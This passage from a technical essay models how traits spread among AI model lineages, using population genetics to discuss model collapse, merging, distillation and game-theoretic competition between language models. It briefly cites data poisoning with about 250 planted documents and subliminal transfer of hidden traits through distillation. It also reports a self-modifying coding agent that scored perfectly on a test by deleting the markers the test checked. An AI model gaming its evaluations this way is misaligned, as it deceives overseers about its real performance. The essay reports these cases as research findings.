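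Forecasts give some support to the idea of drift plus a measurable bias. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measured how a learner responds to one round of retraining, then combined this with exact sampling probabilities to predict the risk of collapse after six rounds. For nine of ten simple learners, the predicted risks were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The error was 16 points for the tenth because its bias changed from round to round, and a single measurement is a good guide only if the bias stays the same.

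Their experiment on pictures of clothing also shows that counting the items in each category can mislead. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Changes to the recycled images had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and had spread the real bags away from the typical form. Gilestro found a similar problem with smoothing networks, which can keep every kind of item but in badly wrong proportions, and therefore measured how far the whole distribution had moved from the true one.

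### Real data as immigration

Real examples affect the population like immigrants from an unchanging source. The next batch brings back the variant's rivals if the variant has filled the whole sample, and may reintroduce the variant if it has vanished. As long as real data keeps arriving, neither fixation nor loss is permanent, so it is more useful to ask what share the variant holds in the long run.

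Gilestro gives an exact formula for the diversity at which the population settles. When real examples are a small minority, it simplifies to

diversity retained = 2m/(2m + 1),

where m is the number of real examples per generation. One real example keeps about two thirds of the source's diversity and ten keep about 95 per cent, whatever the size of the sample.

We can see why n drops out by tracing two examples from the present sample back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that one of them is a real example is about 2m/n, and the chance that both copy the same example is about 1/n. The two are as different as two draws from the source if we reach a real example first, and identical if we reach a common ancestor first. The odds of reaching a real example first are therefore about 2m to 1, whatever the value of n. Conservation biologists use the same reasoning for their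 rule of one migrant per generation, which they state as a number rather than a percentage.

Rare items may be missing most of the time even when 95 per cent of the diversity is preserved, because common items dominate the diversity measure. With ten real examples per generation, an item that makes up 0.1 per cent of the source arrives about once every hundred generations, and a sample of 10,000 would contain no copy of it about 90 per cent of the time. The operator needs 1,000 real examples per generation for a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one copy, or 10,000 if the item is ten times rarer.

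Targeting real data at a particular topic helps preserve its rare items. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 1,000 items fell into ten topics. Using all the available real examples on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, whereas spreading them evenly across topics preserved 7 per cent. The source of real data also has to stay free of model output, because when a population adopted its own collapsed output as the reference, later real data never restored what the population had lost.

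The rule that the number of real examples matters, and not their share, applies to drift. It does not apply to selection. Suppose that the filter favours the variant by 3 per cent among model-generated examples, that real examples bypass the filter, and that the variant's frequency in the real data is 0.1 per cent. Ignoring chance, the variant settles at these levels:

| Real share of each training set | Long-run frequency of the variant |
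|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.14% |

Ten real examples in a training set of 10,000 would preserve 95 per cent of the diversity if no item had an advantage, but they would hardly hinder this variant. Stopping it requires a share of real data about as large as its advantage. The same is true of sharpening, which also acts on the whole sample in every generation. This is probably why the autoencoder needed about 10 per cent real data to keep all thirty kinds of digit, twice the share the exact model needed to keep 95 per cent of its diversity.

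*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a much stronger filter. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, a simulated user with a strong preference for aeroplanes selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on the selection. Aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, which corresponds to an average advantage of at least 29 per cent per round. When the simulated user preferred cats at the start, cats took over. When real images made up 90 per cent of each training set, all ten classes stayed close to their original shares, whichever class the user preferred.

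Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data leads to a single long-run outcome from any starting point. At the strength of preference they used, the proof guarantees this only if model output makes up less than one ten-billionth of the training data, although a tenth worked in their experiment.

A different remedy is to alternate the filter between conflicting rewards. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes this on the grounds that real data alone only partly restores diversity. If a variant's odds rise 3 per cent in one round and fall 3 per cent in the next, they end almost unchanged.

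### Keeping the old data

All of these calculations assume that each model's output replaces the previous sample. Developers may instead add each new batch to the existing data. The kth batch is then 1/k of the data, so a chance error in it shifts the overall frequencies 1/k as far and removes 1/k² as much diversity. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total loss of diversity from drift, over any number of generations, is at most about that of 1.65 generations of full replacement. With 100 examples per batch, 98 per cent of the diversity is never lost, whereas replacement would leave 37 per cent after 100 generations.

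Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved a matching result for a model that fits a normal distribution to its data, and found the same contrast in practice. When they repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, performance on real text collapsed if new output replaced the old data, but not if it was added to them. When they trained instead on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, which is more realistic when computing power is limited, performance declined slowly and usually levelled off.

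Accumulation also slows selection but never stops it. If the filter acts only on each new batch, the variant's odds rise each generation by 3 per cent divided by the number of batches so far. After 1,000 generations, a variant that started at 0.1 per cent reaches only 0.12 per cent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a stronger filter, which keeps the examples closest to a target. Even when data accumulated, diversity still collapsed, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

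Published papers seem to disagree on whether real data prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks toward zero, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it for the finding that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt progress. *Model non-collapse* (2025), which like Gilestro's model concerns probabilities over separate items, finds that a lasting share of real data avoids collapse entirely. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by "model collapse", adds that such a share is sufficient but not necessary. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) also concludes that it is not necessary, in the case of normal distributions.

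Much of the disagreement over collapse comes from how the term is defined. In the immigration formula, a population with a fixed number of real examples always remains less diverse than its source by about 1/(2m + 1), however large the training set becomes. This is collapse if the term means that more data fails to close the gap, but it is stable if collapse means that diversity vanishes.

How well the count rule applies to language models is less certain. Gilestro cites Kazdan and colleagues, who observed that the number of real examples predicts collapse better than their share of the data. In their fine-tuning experiment, the number alone explained 59 per cent of the variation in performance and the share alone 34 per cent, but each added information that the other lacked. With more than 1,024 real examples, a purely real data set beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples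 alongside synthetic ones. That result concerns overall performance in a single round, not which items survive many rounds.

Gilestro also points to an experiment in which about 250 planted documents taught a rare behaviour to models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much other text. This fits a rule based on the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but this experiment too involved a single round of training. It also suggests that a behaviour's frequency in a model's output can differ greatly from its frequency in the training data, which departs from the inheritance model more seriously than mild smoothing or sharpening does.

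### Selection on agreement

Some filters can only compare outputs with one another, not with the truth. Riis distinguishes publication that reflects the statistical status quo from publication that favors quality, correctness or novelty. In an artificial language of five symbols, agents looked a few steps ahead before they published. When they published whatever they generated, the text lost all structure beyond the short span that a basic model can learn, and looking ahead stopped being useful. When the publication rule favored deeper structure, some of that structure lasted.

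Gilestro tested a more extreme case in a simulation of 60 agents, each with 12 traits whose effects depended on one another. The agents evolved for 80 generations under a score that could combine their true fitness with their agreement with the rest of the population. When the score gave some weight to true fitness, the population came close to the best possible combination of traits, helped by merging and a rule that preserved diversity. When the score measured only agreement, the population settled on a shared combination well below the best.

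Gilestro acknowledges that this version "fails by construction", since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The size of the gap also depends on settings that the simulation did not vary. The result is still relevant to new variants, because an agent with a new variant agrees with none of the other 59 agents on the trait that the variant changes. The variant therefore starts with the lowest possible agreement score, however useful it is.

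## Merging, distillation and directed change

A developer can acquire a rival's improvement without adopting the rival's model, either by merging the two models or by training its own model on the rival's output. The improvement may then spread to every model in use even if the model that first had it leaves no descendants.

A trait reaches fixation when every model has it, and a lineage reaches fixation when every model descends from the same ancestor. A trait and the lineage it arose in spread or vanish together if the variant arises only once, inheritance is exact and each model has one parent, because every carrier then descends from the first one. Copying between lineages allows a trait to reach fixation even if its original lineage doesn't. Haldane's 2s gives the chance that both reach fixation, so it can badly underestimate how likely a behaviour is to spread when such copying occurs.

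### Traits that pass between lineages

Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass from one cell to another. *Fixation probability of mobile genetic elements such as plasmids* (Tazzyman and Bonhoeffer, 2013) gives the probability that such a gene takes over as about 2(s + β), where β is the rate of transfer while the gene is rare. The formula follows from the earlier branching argument. If each carrier passes the gene to β rivals per generation, it accounts for 1 + s + β carriers in the next generation instead of 1 + s, and whether those carriers are its own offspring doesn't affect the risk of early loss.

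With s = 0.03 and β = 0.05, the formula gives a fixation probability of 16 per cent (the exact equation gives 14), compared with 6 per cent without transfer. By the same formula, a trait that reduces its carriers' fitness by 3 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of fixation, because it spreads to rivals faster than its carriers decline.

Stevenson, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Gene mobility promotes the spread of resistance in bacterial populations*, tested this with genes for mercury resistance. They put the genes on the chromosome in 18 populations and on a plasmid in another 18, and mixed each population half and half with a sensitive strain. After eight days with mercury, resistance had taken over in both groups. Without mercury, the chromosomal version stayed near 50 per cent, but the plasmid version still took over by spreading into the other strain's cells, even though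 carrying the plasmid reduced fitness. At the highest dose of mercury, the original carriers outgrew the other strain. The experiment can't test early loss, because half the cells were carriers at the start.

According to *What Is Speciation?*, a gene is usually expected to spread alone if exchange between lineages is fast relative to selection, and otherwise to carry its whole genome with it. Yu, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome*, confirmed 124 cases, across 66 taxa of gut bacteria, in which a whole genome had taken over its niche. But taxa with such takeovers exchanged genes about as often as taxa without them, so frequent exchange does not ensure that a useful trait will spread separately from its original lineage.

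The closest AI counterpart to a plasmid is distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation as a common way to compress and adapt language models, including by training smaller models on a larger one's written reasoning. For distillation, β is the number of students per carrier, counting only students that would otherwise lack the trait, multiplied by the chance that such a student acquires it. If there is one such student for every ten carriers and the chance of transfer is 50 per cent, β = 0.05.

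Distillation can pass on traits that nobody meant to transfer. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that appear unrelated to it, even after developers have filtered out every reference to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this as the student learning a direction in its internal activity that matches the one behind the teacher's trait. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not appear between different base models. A hidden trait could therefore spread within a model family but not beyond it, whereas a trait visible in the training examples could cross to other families. The review also lists as an open question whether such traits last through repeated distillation. A trait that survives one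 round of copying may still be lost over the many rounds that a variant with a small advantage needs to take over.

### Blending inheritance

Merging can dilute a rare variant's advantage, a problem Darwin's critics noticed before anyone understood genes. In *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin imagined a million animals of which 10,000 survive to breed. One of the million has twice the usual chance of surviving, or one in fifty, so it will probably die before breeding. If it does breed, its mate is ordinary and its young fall between the two parents. Their young are closer still to the average, and after a few generations the advantage is too small to matter.

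Jenkin conceded that if all descendants kept the full advantage, they would "supplant the old species entirely". This overstates the advantage's chances, because the first animal may die before it has any descendants. In Jenkin's example, an undiluted advantage would persist in only about 1.6 per cent of cases, counting from the animal's birth.

Jenkin's arithmetic was also wrong. *Jenkin’s “swamping” argument*, a University of Utah reading guide, credits A. S. Davis with pointing out the error in 1871. Jenkin assumed that the surviving animal would have 100 young, but 10,000 survivors form only 5,000 pairs, so each pair needs 200 young to produce the next million. With 200 young, the number of the animal's descendants doubles each generation while each one's share of the advantage halves, so blending spreads the improvement thinly without destroying it.

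Blending does weaken selection. Suppose the first carrier has a 3 per cent advantage and its descendants always mate with ordinary individuals, so the advantage halves each generation. Selection multiplies the carriers' total contribution to the population by 1.03 in the first generation, 1.015 in the second and 1.0075 in the third, and the product never exceeds 1.07, however many generations pass. With exact inheritance, selection multiplies the expected number of carriers by 1.03 every generation while they are rare.

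Blending also reduces the variation that selection acts on. Averages of two unrelated parents have half the variance of the parents. If a developer repeatedly replaced every model with the average of two random ones, less than a thousandth of the original variance would remain after ten rounds, unless new differences arose.

Gilestro proves a related result for the inheritance model of retraining, in which a child learns from n examples drawn either from one randomly chosen parent or from the average of N parents' outputs. If only some parents have a rare item, averaging makes it N times more likely to be present in the mixture but N times rarer when it is present, and these two effects cancel.

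Averaging over several parents barely raises the chance that a child sees a rare behaviour. Suppose that one parent in ten produces the behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, and the child learns from 1,000 outputs. If the child has a single parent, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting the one that produces the behaviour and then a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it, or 0.95 per cent overall. If the child learns equally from all ten, the behaviour appears once in 100,000 outputs, and the chance of seeing it is 1.0 per cent.

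The cancellation fails for more common behaviours. If the one parent produced the behaviour once in 100 outputs, the child's training data would include it 10 per cent of the time with a single parent and 63 per cent of the time with the average. When the data did include it, there would usually be one or two examples with the average, compared with ten with a single parent.

A better method would keep each item at the frequency it has in the parent that produces it most. When Gilestro simulated this method, each additional parent improved the survival of rare items. The method requires some way of checking which parent's version is worth keeping.

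### Merged specialists

Developers usually merge models by averaging their weights, not their outputs. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so the proof applies only by analogy. Still, averaging shrinks a change found in only one of N parents to 1/N of its size. Routing avoids this by keeping every specialist intact and sending each question to the model trained for it.

Gilestro compared the two methods on language models. Each specialist was a frozen base model with a small set of extra weights trained on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy versions, a model made by merging three specialists scored higher than any of the three. With a 0.5-billion-parameter base, merged models scored 0.65 on average and the best specialist 0.59, over five training runs with different random seeds. With a 7-billion-parameter base, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81 over three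 seeds. With a base model from another laboratory, they were 0.66 and 0.61 over five seeds.

Most of the benefit of merging was competence across a broader range of tasks. With that third base model, the merged model scored 0.32 on its weakest type of task, compared with 0.13 for the best specialist. The method of combining the weights may also matter. At the smallest size, a merge that dropped conflicting changes clearly beat the best specialist overall, while a plain average beat it in four of five seeds.

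On deliberately hard tasks, averaging lost its overall advantage. Over three seeds with the 7-billion-parameter base, the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, while routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in every seed. With the other laboratory's base, routing scored 0.33, while the averaged model scored 0.17, which was below the best single specialist.

Gilestro attributes the difference to how much skill averaging can remove. The 7-billion-parameter base model could already do most of the easy tasks, so diluting the specialists' training did little harm. On hard tasks, the skill existed only in the specialists' added weights. A new variant's advantage is much like the skill on hard tasks, because the rest of the population lacks it.

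### Combining rival improvements

Merging can also rescue variants from clonal interference. Biologists call the benefit of combining competing improvements in one lineage the Fisher-Muller effect.

In the earlier example, a tenth of a population of 100,000 carries variant A, which has a 3 per cent advantage, when variant B, with a 10 per cent advantage, appears in an individual without A. Without merging, A disappears if B establishes. If B does establish, it reaches a tenth of the population after nearly 90 generations, and by then A has risen to about half. If one new model in a thousand is a merger of two random models, about ten new models per generation combine A with B at that point. A merged model that keeps both improvements in full has an advantage of about 13 per cent over a model with neither, and nearly a one in five chance of establishing. About two combined lines therefore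 establish in every generation, and A takes over along with B.

Whether merging saves A depends on how the merger works. If averaging halves both improvements, the merged model has an advantage of only 6.6 per cent, so it loses to models that carry B alone, and A still disappears.

*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) tested the effect in *E. coli*. Half of the 32 populations carried a plasmid that let cells exchange chromosomal genes, and the other half carried a disabled version. After 1,000 generations at a high mutation rate, fitness had risen by about 43 per cent with exchange and 32 per cent without. At a low mutation rate, where fewer beneficial mutations compete, it rose by 32 per cent with exchange and 29 per cent without.

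Cooper also followed mutations in one gene as they spread. They took an average of 300 generations to go from first detection to fixation with exchange, and 900 without. In the two populations without exchange, the mutation's advantage over its current rivals fell from about 4 per cent to zero or below, because the rivals had acquired improvements of their own. Six populations are too few to compare the times precisely, but the fall in advantage is direct evidence of interference.

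Language models benefited less when merging continued over several generations. Gilestro started three lineages from one base model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each generation, every lineage learned one of six skills, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. It trained on 300 new examples and 150 examples of earlier skills. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so that merging could add skills a lineage lacked early on but not by the end.

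| Merging policy | Final accuracy, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Compulsory merging with another lineage kept pace for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging initially led 0.68 to 0.60 but later lost its lead. By the sixth generation, the lineages with a choice were refusing all mergers.

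None of these lineages could die out, so Gilestro added selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. Merging still gave no lasting advantage. The final scores were 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging, and optional merging scored lower in every seed. Every lineage was going to learn all six skills anyway, so merging could only help them learn sooner. The result might differ if some improvements arose in only one lineage, which is the relevant case for a rare variant.

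### Conflicting conventions

Two models may be impossible to merge because they answer the same kind of question differently. Gilestro taught pairs of language models to sort lists without being told the direction. One model in each pair learned to sort in ascending order and the other in descending order. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 under its own convention, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in the three seeds. In small image classifiers, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of conflicting labels rose.

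Long separation did not cause such damage in these tests. Two image networks that had each forgotten the other's categories scored about 0.50 alone and 0.955 when averaged. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, the parents' disagreement on test questions moderately predicted how much merging would hurt performance (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not predict it.

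A variant that adds a new skill can therefore pass through a merger more easily than one that changes how models handle a familiar question. Distillation avoids this difficulty because a student model can learn the new convention in place of the old one.

Conflict between skills does not fully explain the collapse under compulsory merging. Two of the six skills used incompatible answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2". When Gilestro moved both to the last two generations, the collapse still began in the fourth, before either was added. The timing may have depended on the age of the added weights or the number of skills they held, but the two effects can't be separated because age and number rose together in every version of the experiment.

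### Learning that descendants inherit

In the standard theory, a variant spreads only because its carriers reproduce more than others do. Models can also change while in use and pass on what they have learned, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed animals do. Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much difference this makes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits that generation's conditions reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action matches the chance that the action succeeds. At the start, one action's chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best mix, and the rest follow the old one.

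Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations and counted the generations until the population had eliminated 99 per cent of its lost growth:

- **Darwinian evolution** took about 145 generations. Behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the rare adapted lineage has to replace the other.
- **Lamarckian evolution** took about 22. The common lineage closes a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the progress.
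- **Agent-directed evolution** took about 6.2. Before learning, each generation also tries a modification that closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

Most of the delay under Darwinian selection occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare. It grows about 8 per cent faster than the other lineage, so it needs ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations, to grow 10,000-fold relative to the other and become common. Learning removes this wait because the lineage that is already common improves. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so closing nine tenths of the gap removes about 99 per cent of the loss. This takes about 22 steps if each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, since 0.9 to the power of 22 is about 0.1.

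The trait takes over, but the lineage that had it first gains little because its advantage disappears as the other lineages learn the trait. With these parameters, the first lineage's share typically rises from 0.01 per cent to only about 0.015 per cent.

Lo and Zhao treat both lineages as large, so neither can die out by chance. They also assume that learning always moves in the right direction and, in the directed case, that an outside evaluator picks the best modification. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the common lineage settles on that target, and trying more modifications only gets it there faster. If the evaluator favours a mix of 55 per cent when 60 is best, for example, the adapted lineage keeps an advantage of about 0.5 per cent per generation and needs some 1,800 generations to become common and correct the error.

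Lo and Zhao give a real example of a faulty target from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

### The same improvement from many sources

*Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* recounts Darwin's reply to Jenkin. In 1869, Darwin accepted that a single variation had a very poor chance of spreading. He added that some variations "frequently recur", because similar organisms respond similarly to the same conditions, and that useful ones would soon replace the original form. His reply did not depend on how inheritance works.

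*The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut* reports that bacteria in the intestines of mice repeatedly acquired beneficial mutations in the same gene or group of genes, and that the population visibly changed within two days. Lineages that had acquired the same trait separately spread side by side, which biologists call a soft sweep.

Directed change can make an improvement recur far more often than random mutation does. Suppose that in each round, 1 per cent of the models without an improvement acquire it independently because developers are working on the same problem. In a population of 100,000, that gives 1,000 new carriers in the first round. With a 3 per cent advantage, about 940 of their lines would eventually die out if no more carriers appeared. Because new carriers keep appearing, the trait reaches half the population in about 40 rounds, compared with 390 for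 a single copy that grows at the average rate for carriers. Each line would then make up less than 1 per cent of the population.

Such a trait can spread without an advantage. With s = 0, recurrence alone takes it to half the population in 69 rounds. If the trait lowers its carriers' fitness by 3 per cent, it still settles at about a third of the population, where new carriers appear as fast as selection removes old ones. With the same disadvantage, it would take over completely if developers introduced it into more than 3 per cent of the remaining models in each round.

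## Advantages that depend on rivals or fade with time

The estimate of 2s assumes that a variant's advantage stays the same while it spreads. But the advantage may change as the variant becomes more common, which biologists call frequency dependence. It may also change because customers, tasks or the size of the population change.

### A game between two types

Evolutionary game theory treats the payoff from an encounter as reproductive fitness. Traulsen and Hauert (*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, 2008) derive the probability of fixation when two types play such a game in a finite population. Two invented examples show the main cases. In both, AI agents work in random pairs, and an ordinary agent leaves one successor on average, regardless of its partner's type.

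The first variant uses a new message format. Each carrier leaves an average of 1.09 successors if all its partners use the format too, but only 0.97 if none do. When a fraction x of the agents carry the variant, its advantage is 0.09x − 0.03(1 − x) = −0.03 + 0.12x, so it tends to become rarer when fewer than a quarter of the agents carry it.

The second variant exploits the habits of ordinary agents. Its carriers leave 1.03 successors on average among ordinary agents but only 0.91 among other carriers, which gives an advantage of 0.03 − 0.12x when a fraction x of the population has the variant. The variant therefore spreads only until a quarter of the population has it.

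Kimura's formula extends to both cases. If A(y) is the area under the advantage curve between frequencies 0 and y, a variant at frequency x reaches fixation with probability S(x)/S(1), where

S(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(−2N × A(y)) dy.

For a single copy, this gives:

| Population | Gains when common | Gains when rare | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.07% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | almost 0 | 0.1% |

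In a small population, drift can carry the message format past the 25 per cent mark. In a population of 1,000, the format must reach 250 carriers while selection works against it, and it succeeds about once in 280,000 attempts. A developer can avoid this barrier by installing the format on many machines at once. If it starts in 20 per cent of a population of 1,000, it has a 22 per cent chance of taking over, and if it starts in 35 per cent, the chance is 94 per cent.

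The second variant almost never reaches fixation in a large population, but it can persist for a long time. In a population of 100,000, a single copy has close to the usual 5.8 per cent chance of escaping early loss, because its advantage is nearly 3 per cent while it is rare. If it escapes, it rises to a quarter of the population and usually stays within a percentage point of that level. Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that fixation is slow in such games, and Traulsen and Hauert add that fixation time grows exponentially with population size. Even in a population of 1,000, the variant would last roughly 60,000 generations and then almost certainly disappear. The green worms in the extinction experiment showed the same pattern, with a balance near 5 per cent.

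### The one-third rule

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues) gives a simple test for variants that have an advantage only when common. In a large population under very weak selection, a single copy of such a variant is more likely to take over than a single copy of a neutral one if its advantage begins at a frequency below one third. The message format passes because its advantage begins at one quarter.

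Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain where the number comes from. An invasion attempt starts with one copy and ends in loss or fixation. During the attempt, the number of carriers changes most often while carriers are few, because the number of changes at frequency x is proportional to 1 − x. The average of x with those weights is 1/3, so if the advantage is a straight-line function of x, its average over the attempt is its value at x = 1/3. For the message format that is −0.03 + 0.04, or 1 per cent. A constant advantage of 1 per cent would give a single copy a 10.9 per cent chance of fixation in a population of ten, close to the 11.1 per cent in the table.

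Selection is weak enough for the rule to apply if the population size multiplied by the advantage is well below 1. In the example, the rule still gives the right answer for 100 agents but fails for 1,000. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that the stronger selection is, the lower a variant's threshold must be for it to have a better chance of taking over than a neutral variant, and that a threshold above one third is always too high. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) reports that the rule can also fail in growing populations, where selection sometimes helps a variant with a threshold above one third.

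Very small populations are unfavourable too, because a carrier that helps its partner is helping one of its few competitors. Nowak and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. With standard payoffs and n rounds per encounter, it spreads among unconditional defectors once its frequency exceeds 1/(2n − 3). In a large population, a single copy is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral variant if encounters last more than three rounds on average, but in a population of four, the average must exceed 6.75 rounds.

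Passing the test may make little practical difference. In a population of 100, the message format's chance of taking over is 1.07 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral variant. Traulsen and Hauert also show that if the threshold is between one third and two thirds, neither type replaces the other as often as a neutral variant would, so whichever format agents adopted first tends to stay.

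### Language models in a collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured payoffs in a game between language models. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches the target of 120 units, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability they know in advance. Each agent's equal share of the target is 20 units.

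The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Gemini almost always paid 2 units a round and reached the target in every game with copies of itself. Qwen usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of six Qwen agents almost never reached the target. Grok often kept paying after the pool had reached the target. Within any one group, whoever pays less earns more on average, unless a catastrophe is certain to leave everyone with nothing.

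Huynh and colleagues also seated every pair of models together in every possible split, with ten games for each split at each of three risk levels. No model copied another in these games. The researchers calculated selection afterwards from the average payoffs, using an imitation rule. A random agent compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

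where d is the other agent's lead in payoff and β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, a lead of one unit gives a 73 per cent chance of switching. This is very strong selection, because a model with a one-unit lead is 2.7 times as likely to gain an agent as to lose one. In the Moran model, a 3 per cent advantage makes a gain only 1.03 times as likely as a loss.

With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe and β = 1, a single newcomer takes over with these probabilities:

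| Resident model | Newcomer | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Qwen | 26% | almost 0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 56% | almost 0 |
| Qwen | Gemini | 11% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini | 14% | 93% |
| Grok | any of the others | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Any | neutral variant | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Population size matters because it determines what share of the agents a failed group harms. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group. One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents earns 9.5 units on average and the others earn 9.2, so Qwen has a small lead even though its presence roughly halves everyone's payoff. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent shares a group with the lone Qwen agent only 17 per cent of the time, so Gemini agents average 18.1 units while Qwen still earns 9.5.

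Gemini's invasion of a Qwen population resembles the spread of the message format. The first Gemini agent earns slightly less than the residents because one reliable contributor cannot rescue its group, but all-Gemini groups earn 20 units each. In a population of 30, the first Gemini agent's chance of taking over is twice that of a neutral variant. The one-third rule cannot predict this result because selection is strong and the game has six players. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) explains that when more than two players interact, whether a variant is more likely to take over than a neutral one no longer depends simply on the threshold frequency.

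Stronger selection makes a variant with a small advantage more likely to take over. Huynh and colleagues report fixation probabilities only for a selection strength of β = 1, but probabilities for other strengths can be calculated from their formula and payoffs. In a population of six with a 90 per cent risk, a single Qwen agent replaces Gemini 17 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, hardly more often than a neutral variant would, and 96 per cent of the time at β = 10.

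The paper shows how the strength of selection, β, affects each model's long-run share. If newcomers arrive rarely, the population nearly always consists of a single model, and a model's share is the fraction of time that it holds the population. At 90 per cent risk, Qwen's share in a population of six rises from 27 to 47 to 99 per cent as β goes from 0.1 to 1 to 10. In a population of 30, Gemini's share is 79 per cent at β = 0.1 and nearly 100 per cent at the higher values. At β = 1, Gemini overtakes Qwen once the population reaches seven. When the risk is only 10 per cent, missing the target does little harm, and Qwen leads in both populations at every strength.

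These rankings depend on the prompt and on which models take part. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units, so it no longer contributed less than its share. When they left Qwen out of the calculation, GPT-5.6 Luna became the favourite in the population of six. The study shows that a model's advantage can reverse depending on which other models are present, but not that users or developers would copy models according to such payoffs.

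### Separate niches

Two models may also coexist because they serve different uses or budgets. Suppose 40 per cent of users want the most capable model and 60 per cent want the cheapest. A variant that makes models more capable but more expensive has a 3 per cent advantage with the first group and a 10 per cent disadvantage with the second. If every model had to serve both groups, the variant's average advantage would be −4.8 per cent and it would die out. If each group has its own models, the variant has the usual 5.8 per cent chance of taking over the first group's models and does not spread in the second's.

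The standard formulas still apply within a niche, with N as the number of models in that niche. But a variant that has replaced all its competitors there may be in only 40 per cent of all models. It can spread further if developers copy it into the other niche and it is useful there.

A better version of the same type can displace a niche's current occupant. In the bacterial simulations of *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, two strains could often coexist, but when a distinct third strain was added, one of the three always died out. Repeated invasions led to a stable pair of strains. Over another 50,000 simulated days, no substantially different strain displaced either one, but slightly different strains soon became dominant.

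### Advantages that do not last

A successful variant with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000 takes about 620 generations to reach fixation. If a generation is a monthly retraining round, that is nearly 52 years, several times as long as large language models have existed. Developers replace their base models far sooner, and users' preferences change too.

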